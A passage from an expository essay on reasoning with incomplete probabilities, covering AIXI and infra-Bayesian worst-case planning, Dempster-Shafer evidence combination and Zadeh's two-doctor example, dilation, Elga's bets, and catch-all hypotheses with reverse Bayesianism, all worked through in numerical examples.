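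The gain is limited, because Leike and Hutter showed that converging estimates are already enough to approximate AIXI's policy to any desired accuracy. Wyeth and Hutter point out that rising estimates don't directly improve that result, though they can help to prove that a version of AIXI with limits on running time and program length approaches the ideal agent. Being easy to approximate is also no evidence that a value is correct, since a value of 0 for every policy would be even easier to approximate.

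### Planning against an environment that no hypothesis fully describes

Worst-case planning has a separate and more ambitious justification in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020. The theory starts from a problem with AIXI's hypotheses. Convergence proofs usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly, but the physical world is far more complex than any agent inside it and contains other agents just as complex. A realistic agent can at best have hypotheses that get some features of the world right.

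An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes some features of the environment and leaves the rest open. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well the robot's own movements and the objects it handles. People are harder to predict, and may react to what the robot did last week, so the model gives only a set of possible distributions for their behaviour.

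Formally, a model $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a closed convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. In each round, the environment may use any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The action's guaranteed reward is

$$f^M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbf{E}_{\mu}[r],$$

and the best guarantee that the model offers is the largest $f^M(a)$ over all actions. An agent's regret over $T$ rounds is $T$ times that best guarantee minus the reward it actually expects, in the least favourable environment that fits the model.

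A learner with low regret on every model in its class is less pessimistic than the definition suggests, because it assumes the worst only about what none of its models describes. Suppose that under one model a slot machine pays out at least 40 per cent of the time, and under another at least 90 per cent. If both models are true, low regret on the second requires the learner to earn about 0.9 per round. Appel and Kosoy note that such a learner therefore does about as well as the most favourable true model guarantees, or better.

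They also prove that such learning is possible in several settings. In one, the agent repeatedly plays short episodes in a world with finitely many states, and an opponent may choose the next state's distribution from a set. Their algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. An earlier bound grew with the two-thirds power. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve the same regret.

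Infra-Bayesian agents also handle missing probability in an unusual way when they learn something. Suppose an agent will receive 1 unless event E happens, and that if E happens it must choose between plans X and Y. It treats two distributions as admissible:

| | Probability of E | Reward for X after E | Reward for Y after E |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second distribution | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

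At the start, a plan to choose X guarantees 0.8, since it is worth $0.5+0.5\times0.6=0.8$ under the first distribution and 0.92 under the second. A plan to choose Y guarantees only 0.7. If E then happens and the agent normalizes each distribution in the usual way, X guarantees 0.2 and Y guarantees 0.4, so the agent abandons its plan and chooses Y, although nothing unexpected has occurred.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam et al., 2026) describes the rule that prevents this. The agent leaves each distribution unnormalized, with a total of 0.5 or 0.1. The missing probability belongs to cases that the evidence has ruled out, and for each distribution the agent records the reward expected from them under that distribution, here 0.5 or 0.9. The guarantees are still 0.8 for X and 0.7 for Y, so the agent keeps to its plan.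 A final rescaling applies to the whole set at once and doesn't change the ranking.

### Does ignorance justify pessimism?

The main argument for planning against the worst admissible environment is that, if the true environment fits the model, the agent is guaranteed at least the value it calculated, however the open part turns out. Planning for the best case gives no such guarantee. The guarantee is only as good as the model, though, as the 4/3 in the perilous environment showed.

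Infra-Bayesian agents can hold a prior over many hypotheses and assume the worst only within each one. This largely answers the common worry that a pessimistic agent will never do anything because it can always imagine a disaster. If a hypothesis allows disaster whatever the agent does, it lowers the value of every action by the same amount and so doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. The possibility of disaster would affect the choice in the perilous environment, where the agent's own action determines how likely a stop is.

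Aryal and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of pessimism in a simulation with two slot machines. One paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In risky worlds, the better machine also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent left the probability of being in a risky world unspecified and planned for the worse possibility. The Bayesian agents started with a definite probability of being in one.

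When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that knew this did exactly as well as the pessimist, with a median regret of 9.6. A Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1 per cent had a median regret of 609.6 and suffered the catastrophic loss in 65 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent for the pessimist. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the pessimist had a median regret of 39.6, while a Bayesian agent with the right prior had 0.4. The machines differ by 0.4 per play, so the pessimist's regret was equivalent to 99 plays on the worse machine.

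If we treat these medians as typical losses, pessimism does better than the overconfident prior once more than about 6 per cent of worlds are risky. But anyone who knew that percentage could use it as a prior and wouldn't need pessimism. The experiment supports worst-case planning as protection against a badly wrong prior when one possible loss is enormous, but it doesn't show that ignorance in general justifies such planning. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the amount of protection adjustable, with a parameter that sets how many world-models the agent guards against.

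Wyeth and Hutter, who proposed the credal set for AIXI, concede that treating the lost probability as imprecise does not by itself justify pessimism. They suggest that a well-founded form of normalization might work instead.

One reply is that an agent steers the parts of the world it understands towards results it prefers. It can't steer what it can't predict, so the parts it can't predict will probably turn out worse than the rest. That seems right in most situations, but an agent whose circumstances are already worse than chance would produce could gain from events outside its control.

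Even where the reply holds, it supports expecting a mediocre result, not the worst one. This difference doesn't matter in the original perilous environment, where every continuation gives a reward of at least 1, so pessimists and optimists both prefer action 2. It does matter once 0 is added to the possible rewards. An agent that expects a middling reward of 1 per step after a stop then values action 2 at 4/3 and takes it, while one that expects the worst values it at 2/3 and refuses.

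The worst case deserves more weight when something in the unknown part of the world is working against the agent. Appel and Kosoy mention a system that manages investments while other traders study its past behaviour and try to profit from it. Semimeasure loss involves no such opponent, because it comes from programs that stop making predictions when they halt or loop.

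## Test cases for combining and updating incomplete beliefs

Reasoners usually get evidence from more than one source. Belief functions have a rule for combining these sources, and it can leave some probability missing even when each source has assigned all of its probability.

Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, describes a witness who says that a murderer is a man. The listener considers the witness 70 per cent reliable, and would learn nothing about the murderer from an unreliable witness. So the listener puts a mass of 0.7 on "man" and 0.3 on the whole frame, "man or woman". "Man" then has a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 1. Ordinary probability, starting from even odds, would give 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. Smets leaves out the extra 0.15 because nobody picked the murderer at random from a population that is half male.

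Suppose the only male suspects are Phil and Tom. The mass of 0.7 then supports the pair, and if the police clear Phil, all of it moves to Tom. The transferable belief model takes its name from this transfer of mass.

Dempster's rule, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster, combines two sources with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$:

$$m_{12}(A)=\sum_{B\cap C=A}m_1(B)\,m_2(C).$$

If one source supports the set $B$ and the other supports $C$, the product of their masses goes to the set of outcomes that $B$ and $C$ share. If they share none, the product goes to the empty set, and Smets leaves it there. The normalized version of the rule, which Glenn Shafer used in the 1976 book that founded the theory, discards the mass on the empty set and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

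Both versions assume that the sources are distinct. Denœux (2007) explains in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* that no item of evidence should count twice. Two doctors who have read the same scan are therefore not distinct sources. Critics complained that the theory offers no test for distinctness. Shafer (2016) replies in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* that Bayesian conditioning depends on the same kind of intuitive judgement about independence.

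### Two doctors and a tumour

In 1984 Lotfi Zadeh published a counterexample to the normalized rule. One doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour. Another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The doctors agree only on the tumour, which gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Every other pair of diagnoses is contradictory, so the remaining 0.9999 goes to the empty set. Normalizing divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, which gives the tumour a probability of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. The result would be the same if each doctor had given the tumour a probability of one in a million.

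Defenders of the rule point out that the first doctor gave concussion zero probability and the second gave meningitis zero. If both are right, a tumour is the only diagnosis left, however unlikely it seemed. A Bayesian who started with equal probabilities for the three diseases and treated the doctors' findings as independent would reach the same conclusion. Skau, Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals*, compare the case to naive Bayes, a common statistical method that also multiplies evidence as if it were independent. They also question whether the listed outcomes exclude one another. In their version, two forecasters disagree about rain and snow, which can fall together, and a patient can likewise have two conditions.

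The result also assumes that both doctors are completely reliable. The standard way to drop that assumption is discounting, which multiplies a source's masses by its reliability and moves the remaining mass to the whole frame. If each doctor is 99 per cent reliable, the normalized rule gives meningitis and concussion a belief of about 0.49 each and the tumour about 0.015, down from 1. Skau and colleagues consider the problem reduced but not solved, and the empty-set mass before normalization is indeed still 0.98.

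In 2005 Rolf Haenni argued that the strange result comes from a poor model, not from Dempster's rule. Boivin (2022), in *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example*, builds an alternative model in which the first doctor never considered concussion, the second never considered meningitis, and the patient has a disease that at least one of them named. Dempster's rule then gives the tumour a belief of 0.0001 and a plausibility of about 0.02, while meningitis and concussion each have a plausibility of 0.99. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified case, not Zadeh's own.

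That objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the normalized rule is wrong. If both doctors are reliable and consider the diagnoses they gave zero to be impossible, the tumour is the right answer. Otherwise, the inputs were wrong. The rule's defect is that its output doesn't show which situation applies. Two doctors who were both certain of a tumour would also give it a combined belief of 1, but the total before normalization would be 1 instead of 0.0001. *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) similarly recommends normalizing only when the frame is complete and the sources do not conflict strongly. Zadeh (2013) goes further in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, allowing sources to be combined only if a single conflict-free body of data could have produced them both.

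Other rules move the conflicting mass elsewhere. The figures below are for Zadeh's case, and concussion always gets the same figure as meningitis. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several of these rules on a version of the case with 0.9 and 0.1, and finds the same pattern.

| Where the conflicting 0.9999 goes | Tumour | Meningitis |
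|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (normalized rule) | 1 | 0 |
| The empty set (Smets) | 0.0001 | 0 |
| The whole frame (Yager) | 0.0001 to 1 | 0 to 0.9999 |
| The set of the two clashing diagnoses (Dubois and Prade) | 0.0001 to 0.0199 | 0 to 0.99 |
| The two clashing diagnoses, in proportion to their masses | 0.0003 | 0.4999 |

The last three rules seem more sensible here, but Denœux notes that the results of such alternatives generally depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose two doctors are certain of meningitis and a third is certain of concussion. Yager's rule ends in total ignorance if the third doctor speaks last, but in certainty of meningitis if one of the other two does.

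### Why Smets kept the conflict

Smets gave up normalization because of Zadeh's objection, after a conversation with Zadeh and Yager in 1980. Smets's 1992 analysis of unnormalized beliefs also offers two formal arguments. One is that plausibility is the most support an event could ever receive, so new evidence should never raise it, yet normalization can. Smets concedes that this argument depends on a particular definition of plausibility.

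The other argument concerns mixtures. Suppose a fair coin selects one of two programs. The program for heads always prints 1. The program for tails prints 0 with probability 0.1 and otherwise hangs. Someone then reports that the selected program printed something. Without normalization, "1" has a mass of 0.5, "0" has 0.05 and the empty set has 0.45, whether we update before or after averaging the two programs' masses. With normalization, updating first gives "1" a probability of 0.5, but averaging first gives it 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91.

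Smets requires the two orders to agree, which rules out normalization. But 0.91 is the correct answer here, because the other program usually prints nothing, so the report is evidence that the coin landed heads. The answer of 0.5 ignores this evidence. The example supports keeping the masses unnormalized until the end of the calculation, but it gives no reason against normalizing them then.

The better argument for Smets's approach is that the empty-set mass can alert a reasoner to conflicting evidence. If one witness says that an event happened and another says that it did not, all the mass goes to the empty set, which correctly reflects that the evidence supports neither claim. Smets argues that the larger this mass is, the more seriously a reasoner should reconsider the evidence. The model sets no threshold for doing so, and deciding which source to distrust requires information from outside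 the model.

### Conflict or an outcome outside the frame

Smets lets the empty-set mass stand for both conflict and worlds the reasoner never conceived, and critics object that one number cannot represent both. Suppose two people independently judge that a die is fair, so each gives every face a mass of 1/6. Combining their judgements without normalization gives each face 1/36 and leaves 5/6 on the empty set, even though the two agree completely and neither suspects that the die might land on an edge.

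Now suppose that both do allow for an edge, and each puts 0.1 on the empty set and 0.15 on every face. The combined empty-set mass is 0.865, barely more than before. If they instead list "something else" as a seventh outcome and assign the 0.1 to it, the combined masses are 0.01 for "something else", 0.0225 for each face and 0.855 for the empty set. After normalization, "something else" has a probability of about 7 per cent. Listing the outcome explicitly separates the chance of a surprise from the conflict between different faces, which the empty-set mass lumps together.

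Without normalization, combining the same report repeatedly moves more and more mass to the empty set. Powell, Roberts and Marshall, in *Pitfalls for recursive iteration in set based fusion*, simulated a source that always gives snow 0.9 and rain 0.1. Snow's mass after $n$ reports is $0.9^n$, so after ten reports about 65 per cent of the mass is on the empty set.

The normalized rule has the opposite fault. With a steady forecast of 0.55 for snow and 0.45 for rain, it makes snow 99 per cent certain after 23 reports. That would be right for 23 independent pieces of evidence, but not for one weather station repeating the same forecast. When Powell and colleagues reversed the 0.9 forecast after 25 reports, the normalized system took about 25 more to respond. They suggest capping the mass on any single outcome and moving the excess to the whole frame, but acknowledge that this also erases what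 the system has learned.

Skau and colleagues avoid empty-set mass by letting evidence support a set such as "neither rain nor snow", which includes types of weather that nobody has listed. In their example, Alice puts 0.9 on "neither hail nor snow" and 0.1 on "not hail". Bob puts 0.9 on "neither rain nor snow" and 0.1 on "not rain". Dempster's rule then gives 0.99 to "none of the three". Sleet, which neither mentioned, has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 because no evidence specifically supports or opposes it.

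Skau and colleagues present this as a solution to Zadeh's case, but it also changes the inputs. A forecaster who says "probably rain" says more than one who says "probably neither hail nor snow". The method suits sources that are good at excluding outcomes, such as a medical test that rules out one disease, and someone must decide in advance which sources those are.

### Turning masses into betting probabilities

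Smets uses belief functions to represent what a reasoner believes, but uses ordinary probabilities for decisions. The formula that converts masses into betting probabilities is

$$\text{BetP}(\omega)=\sum_{A\ni\omega}\frac{m(A)}{|A|\,(1-m(\emptyset))},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of outcomes in $A$. It shares the mass on each set equally among its members and normalizes away the empty-set mass. Some of the classifiers in a later section output masses that this formula can turn into probabilities.

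For the program with 0.3 assigned to "prints 1" and 0.2 to "prints 0", the betting probability of a 1 depends on where the missing 0.5 is assigned. Assigning it to the empty set gives 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and assigning it to the frame {1, 0} gives 0.3 + 0.5/2 = 0.55. If the frame also includes "no output", assigning the 0.5 to the whole frame gives 0.3 + 0.5/3, or about 0.47.

Smets leaves beliefs unnormalized but normalizes them when making decisions. In Zadeh's case, the betting probability of a tumour is again 1. A surgeon who followed the formula would operate on the same patients as one who used the normalized rule, unless the surgeon noticed the 0.9999 on the empty set and questioned the doctors first.

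Smets derives equal sharing mainly from a requirement about mixtures. If a coin toss decides which of two friends will visit, the betting probability that the visitor wants wine should be the average of the two friends' betting probabilities. This requirement is reasonable, but the full formula violates it when the empty-set masses differ. In the earlier two-program example, the betting probabilities of a 1 after the report are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, but the mixture's is 0.91. The derivation therefore supports equal sharing only where there is no empty-set mass.

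Equal sharing also makes the answer depend on how finely someone has divided the outcomes. Smets describes a guard who sees two unfamiliar alarms. One means circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the other means circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. The guard's betting probabilities are 1/2 for C1 and 1/3 for D1. The guard then learns from the manual that C1 and D1 always occur together, but Smets keeps both numbers, arguing that they belong to different bets. A trader could buy a ticket on D1 from the guard for 1/3, sell the guard one on C1 for 1/2, and make a guaranteed profit of 1/6. The guard can prevent this by pricing both tickets on a single list of outcomes, but someone still has to choose the list. Skau and colleagues warn that betting probabilities may be unstable if the frame is probably incomplete.

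### Learning that widens an interval

Credal sets do not need equal sharing, but they have their own test cases. For the program with half its printouts shredded, the probability of a 1 lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Suppose someone also tosses a coin that is independent of the program and lands heads with probability exactly 0.5. A clerk who sees both the coin and the digit then reports a "match", meaning either heads and a 1 or tails and a 0.

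If the program prints 1 with probability $p$, the probability of heads given a match is

$$\frac{0.5\,p}{0.5\,p+0.5\,(1-p)}=p.$$

The exact 0.5 has become an interval from 0.3 to 0.8. If the clerk reports a mismatch, the probability of heads is $1-p$, between 0.2 and 0.7. The reasoner knows beforehand that either report will make it less certain about the coin. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman, who studied this effect in 1993, call it dilation. The philosopher Roger White used a similar case in 2010 to argue against interval-valued belief.

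The usual reply is that the report is relevant because it links the coin to a digit whose probability is unknown. After a match, heads and "prints 1" are the same event, so they must have the same probability. If the program prints 1 in 30 per cent of runs, the coin will show heads in 30 per cent of matches, so a reasoner who stayed at 0.5 would be wrong.

Dempster's rule does not produce dilation in this case. It gives heads a mass of 0.4, tails 0.35 and the empty set 0.25, so the normalized probability of heads is about 0.53. But the evidence doesn't favour 0.53 over any other number between 0.3 and 0.8, so the interval more accurately describes what the reasoner knows.

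A reasoner that judges a bet by its worst admissible expected value may still pay to avoid free information. Suppose a ticket costs 0.45 euros and pays 1 euro for heads. This reasoner would buy the ticket before the report but refuse it after either report, since the lower probability of heads is then 0.3 or 0.2. It would therefore pay up to 0.05 euros not to hear the clerk, even though it could ignore the report. A reasoner with a single probability never has reason to do this when it alone receives the information. An infra-Bayesian agent would stick to its original plan and buy the ticket, but only because it judges its choices partly by cases that the report has already ruled out.

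### Ignorance that never shrinks

Suppose a program prints 1 either in 90 per cent of runs or in 10 per cent, and a reasoner has no idea which. To represent total ignorance, its credal set includes every prior probability between 0 and 1 for the 90 per cent hypothesis. The program then prints 1 in ten consecutive runs, which multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. This would settle the matter under almost any single prior, but a prior of one in a trillion rises only to about 0.35 per cent, and the credal set also contains smaller priors. The interval of posterior probabilities therefore still runs from 0 to 1, and no finite amount of data will shrink it.

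This is called inertia. More runs can't narrow the interval for shredded printouts either, but here the data are highly informative, and the reasoner can't learn from them because of its initial beliefs.

The philosopher James Joyce, who defends credal sets, accepts the result. He argues that learning requires some prior opinion about how evidence should change one's beliefs, and a totally ignorant reasoner has none. Most statisticians instead exclude the priors that change least in response to evidence. The imprecise Dirichlet model (described in a later section) does this by limiting how much weight any prior can carry against the data. Another option is to discard priors that gave the data a relatively low probability. If the reasoner drops every prior that gave the ten 1s less than a tenth of the probability that the best prior did, the only priors left are those that gave the 90 per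 cent hypothesis a probability above about 10 per cent. After updating, all of these put that hypothesis close to certainty. Both repairs work, but someone has to choose the limit or the cut-off, and the reasoner no longer starts out totally ignorant.

A belief function can represent total ignorance by putting all its mass on the whole frame. Under Dempster's rule this has no effect on later evidence, so the reasoner can still learn. Smets's version of Bayes' theorem needs no prior beyond this one. After the ten 1s, it gives the 90 per cent hypothesis a mass of $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, and almost nothing to the alternative, so normalizing makes the hypothesis nearly certain. The other 0.65 goes to the empty set, which is again a false alarm, because ten 1s are the single most likely sequence under the 90 per cent hypothesis.

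### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga's objection, published in 2010, needs no learning at all. It can be put in terms of the shredded printouts, with "prints 1" between 0.3 and 0.8. The reasoner gets two offers, one just after the other, and knows from the start that both are coming:

| | If the digit is 1 | If the digit is 0 | Expected value over the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet against 1 | lose 10 euros | win 15 euros | −5 to 7.5 |
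| Bet on 1 | win 15 euros | lose 10 euros | −2.5 to 10 |
| Both | win 5 euros | win 5 euros | 5 |

Each bet could have a negative expected value, so a rule that makes accepting a bet mandatory only when it is favourable under every admissible distribution allows the reasoner to decline both and give up a guaranteed 5 euros. A reasoner with a single probability would always accept at least one, because the bets' expected values add up to 5 euros. Elga concludes that rational degrees of belief must be single numbers.

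One reply is that the reasoner should choose a plan for both offers together, and that declining both is worse than accepting both, whatever the digit is. Elga anticipates this and answers that once the reasoner has declined the first bet, the second offers the same prospects as it would on its own. If declining the second bet would be acceptable if it were offered alone, it's hard to see why having declined the first should make a difference.

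A reasoner that looks ahead and maximizes its worst expected value can answer Elga's argument without appealing to the past. If it accepts the bet against 1, it will also accept the bet on 1, because the second bet turns a possible expected loss of 5 euros into a certain gain of 5 euros. If it declines the first bet, it foresees that it will decline the second too and end up with nothing, so it accepts both. Elga's case therefore counts against rules that merely permit a reasoner to decline, but not against every way of acting on an interval.

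A reasoner using Smets's betting probability of 0.55 also accepts both bets, with expected values of 1.25 and 3.75 euros, but that probability depends on splitting the unread half equally between 1 and 0. The worst-case reasoner doesn't need this assumption, but it must know in advance about the second offer. Otherwise it declines both bets and misses the certain gain.

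## Philosophical arguments about hypotheses nobody has listed

Someone who bets on a digit in a shredded printout at least knows that it is a 1 or a 0. Scientists rarely have a complete list of the possibilities. In the nineteenth century, physicists argued over whether light was a stream of particles or a wave, but neither theory could explain the sharp dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases. Quantum physics, which nobody had yet proposed, later explained them.

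The catch-all hypothesis, a term from the philosopher Abner Shimony, is the hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Adding it makes any list complete. But Bayes's rule requires the probability of the evidence under every hypothesis, and the catch-all makes no predictions. It covers every theory that nobody has proposed, so the probability of the evidence under it would have to be an average over unknown theories with unknown weights. In *The Appraisal of Theories*, Salmon (1990) calls the question of what this probability is "utterly intractable", because an answer would require predicting the future course of science.

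### What depends on the missing number

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen is careful and a 20 per cent chance if it is careless. All five tests are positive, which has probability $0.01^5=10^{-10}$ for a careful kitchen and $0.2^5=0.00032$ for a careless one.

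Suppose the inspector started with a probability of 45 per cent for each kind of kitchen and 10 per cent for the catch-all. If $x$ is the probability of five positives under the catch-all, the probability of a careless kitchen is now

$$\frac{0.45\times0.00032}{0.45\times0.00032+0.45\times10^{-10}+0.1\,x}.$$

| $x$ | Careless kitchen | None of the above | Careless against careful |
|---|---|---|---|
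| 0 | over 99.99% | 0% | 3.2 million to 1 |
| 0.00032 | 82% | 18% | 3.2 million to 1 |
| 0.01 | 13% | 87% | 3.2 million to 1 |
| 1 | 0.14% | 99.86% | 3.2 million to 1 |

Neither the test results nor Bayes's rule determines which row applies. The ratio in the last column is the same in every row because $x$ affects both kitchens equally.

### Reserving probability or only comparing

Shimony wanted reasoners to keep an open mind by giving every seriously proposed hypothesis a prior probability high enough for it to have a chance of acceptance, and by leaving room for the catch-all. In *Vindication*, Shimony calls the first rule the tempering condition. According to Salmon's longer essay, *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, Shimony thought that the difficulty of science justified fairly low priors for the listed hypotheses and a fairly high one for the catch-all.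 Wenmackers and Romeijn report that Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a number. The two accounts are compatible if "fairly high" was only a rough judgement.

Reserving some probability for a catch-all hypothesis prevents a reasoner from ruling out the truth before anyone has thought of it. When someone proposes a new theory, its prior has to come out of the catch-all's share, a step that the philosopher John Earman called "shaving off". He worried that this would leave too little for later theories. If the catch-all starts with 10 per cent and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth theory gets about 0.01 per cent.

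Salmon's own proposal is to stop evaluating theories one at a time. For two listed theories,

$$\frac{P(T_1\mid E)}{P(T_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(T_1)}{P(T_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid T_1)}{P(E\mid T_2)},$$

and the catch-all drops out. Scientists can therefore choose between rivals without guessing at undiscovered ones.

Salmon acknowledges that this method only compares theories. Galileo's observations of the phases of Venus fitted Copernicus's theory and contradicted Ptolemy's, which settled the matter between those two. But they fitted equally well with Tycho Brahe's system, in which the sun circles the earth and the other planets circle the sun. Likewise, the inspector's 3.2 million to 1 would be the same if her test strips were faulty, so it may not be enough reason to close the restaurant.

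She does have one warning sign, because five positives were very improbable even for a careless kitchen. Low probability alone is a poor warning sign, since any particular sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability below one in a million. But here the careless-kitchen hypothesis made other results far more likely, with a 74 per cent chance of at most one positive. That is a good reason to look for another explanation, but it doesn't give the probability that one exists.

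### Keeping the catch-all without a number

Wenmackers and Romeijn combine the two proposals in what they call open-minded Bayesianism. The catch-all always has a positive prior, but nobody has to say how large it is. In their "vocal" version, its prior $\tau$ and its probability for the evidence $x$ stay in the equations as symbols. If the two kitchens start out equally probable, the probability of a careless one after the tests is

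$$\frac{\tfrac{1-\tau}{2}\times0.00032}{\tfrac{1-\tau}{2}\,(0.00032+10^{-10})+\tau x}.$$

This has no numerical value, but ratios between listed hypotheses still do. The "silent" version leaves out the catch-all and makes every probability conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. A careless kitchen then has a probability of 99.99997 per cent. The inspector normalizes as usual and only adds a statement of the condition.

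It then occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. In the vocal version, she splits $\tau$ into a prior for this new hypothesis and a smaller remainder, so she has to decide what prior the hypothesis would have deserved before the tests. If she gives it the same prior as each of the other two hypotheses, contaminated strips are now 1/0.00032 = 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, and account for 99.97 per cent of the three listed hypotheses' combined probability.

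Going back to the priors in this way answers a puzzle that Clark Glymour raised in 1980. A reasoner who has already updated on some evidence can't update on it again, so it is unclear how old evidence could support a theory invented later. The silent version offers less guidance, because the inspector could assign any current probability to contaminated strips and shrink the other probabilities in proportion, whatever the tests showed. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend the silent version while the list of hypotheses stays the same and the vocal version whenever it changes. They also reply to Earman that a reserve of unspecified size can't run low, though they concede that the worry returns once $\tau$ has a value.

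Retroactive priors also carry a risk, because after every test someone could propose a new hypothesis that fits the results. For example, "the first five dishes are infected and all later ones are safe" also makes five positives certain, and only a low prior keeps it from becoming as probable as contaminated strips. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that open-minded Bayesianism loses the classical guarantee that a reasoner's predictions eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis. The paper's remedy is to treat each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the reasoner did. This restores a version of the guarantee, but the five positives would then give no support to contaminated strips. The inspector would have to run a new test, for instance on a dish she knows is safe.

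Critics also doubt that the catch-all is a meaningful hypothesis. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that "everything else" makes sense only to someone who already grasps the whole space of possibilities. Wenmackers and Romeijn can answer this objection in the inspector example, where each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over test results and the catch-all is all the other distributions. Their answer doesn't cover discoveries that change what people can observe, and they leave that case open. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls more generally and argues that standard Bayesianism needs no amendment, because becoming aware of something new only divides possibilities more finely.

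### When the old ratios should survive

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø turned the idea of preserving ratios into a general rule. Under the rule of Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a reasoner who discovers a new possibility keeps the ratios between the old ones:

$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)},$$

where $P$ is the probability before the discovery and $P^+$ the probability after it.

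The philosopher Richard Bradley, who defends a broad version of the rule, applies it to tomorrow's weather. Suppose someone gives "cold and rainy" a probability of 0.4 and "cold and snowy" 0.1, then realizes that it might be misty instead. If they give mist 0.2, the old probabilities shrink by a fifth, to 0.32 and 0.08, and rain remains four times as probable as snow. This seems right, since thinking of mist provides no evidence about rain or snow. The rule is also the reverse of normalization, so if they later learn that it won't be misty, dividing by 0.8 restores the original probabilities.

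Steele and Stefánsson describe a case where the ratio ought to change. A person sees their partner, who claimed to be working late, enter their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair and aren't just close friends. Someone else then suggests a possibility the person hadn't considered, that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. This makes an affair less probable relative to close friendship, because it gives close friends a reason to meet in secret too.

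The same thing happens to the inspector. If contaminated strips are equally likely in careful and careless kitchens, positive tests from them are no evidence about the kitchen. Since contamination now has a probability of 99.97 per cent, the odds of a careless kitchen against a careful one fall from 3.2 million to 1 back to almost exactly even. The old ratio still holds only between "careless kitchen, working strips" and "careful kitchen, working strips". Wenmackers and Romeijn's calculation compares those two hypotheses, but the inspector needs the odds for the kitchen whether or not the strips work.

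A defender of the rule could say that becoming aware of a new possibility leaves the ratios alone, and that learning then changes them in a separate step. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing in their examples would explain this second step, because no new evidence arrives. They accept that the rule may hold in narrower settings, such as a set of rival theories that exclude one another.

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, presents two cases that make even a narrow version difficult to state. In one, a guest hears singing in the shower of a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest gives each of them a probability of 0.5, and then realizes that there could be another tenant. In the other case, someone is about to see the toss of a fair coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. They then learn that some coins show Stonehenge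 instead. If the new possibility gets 0.2 in each case, the sensible results are:

| | First old possibility | Second old possibility | New possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | landlord, 0.4 | Bob, 0.4 | another tenant, 0.2 |
| Coin | heads, 0.5 | tails with a lion, 0.3 | tails with Stonehenge, 0.2 |

In the flat example, the landlord and Bob should stay equally probable, so the probability that a tenant is singing rises to 0.6. In the coin example, heads and tails should stay equally probable, so only the lion's probability should fall. Keeping heads as probable as the lion would reduce heads to 0.4, which is wrong because a new engraving can't bias the toss. Both examples start with the same numbers and the same logical relations, so no rule based only on those can give the right answer in both.

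Mahtani's explanation is that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor would be mildly surprised to learn of another tenant, but an old friend who had often stayed in the small flat would be astonished. Another, simpler difference is that the 0.5 for tails rests on the fairness of the coin, which has nothing to do with engravings, whereas the 0.5 for "a tenant" came from counting the people who might be singing. A reasoner who stored only the probabilities would lack the information needed to revise them.

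Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by splitting a change in awareness into two stages. The reasoner first revises its picture of what is possible, then extends its probabilities to it. On this view, a rule such as reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second stage, and nobody can state it properly without a theory of the first.

### Acting on an outcome with no known value

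Even a reasoner that knows how much probability to reserve still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose the inspector can close the restaurant today or retest tomorrow with fresh strips, and that she hasn't yet thought of contamination. If one of her listed hypotheses is true, closing today is better by 2 points on average, because a delay exposes more diners to infection. If none is true, closing today is worse by $d$ points. With a probability of $c$ for the catch-all, retesting is better when

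$$c\,d>2\,(1-c).$$

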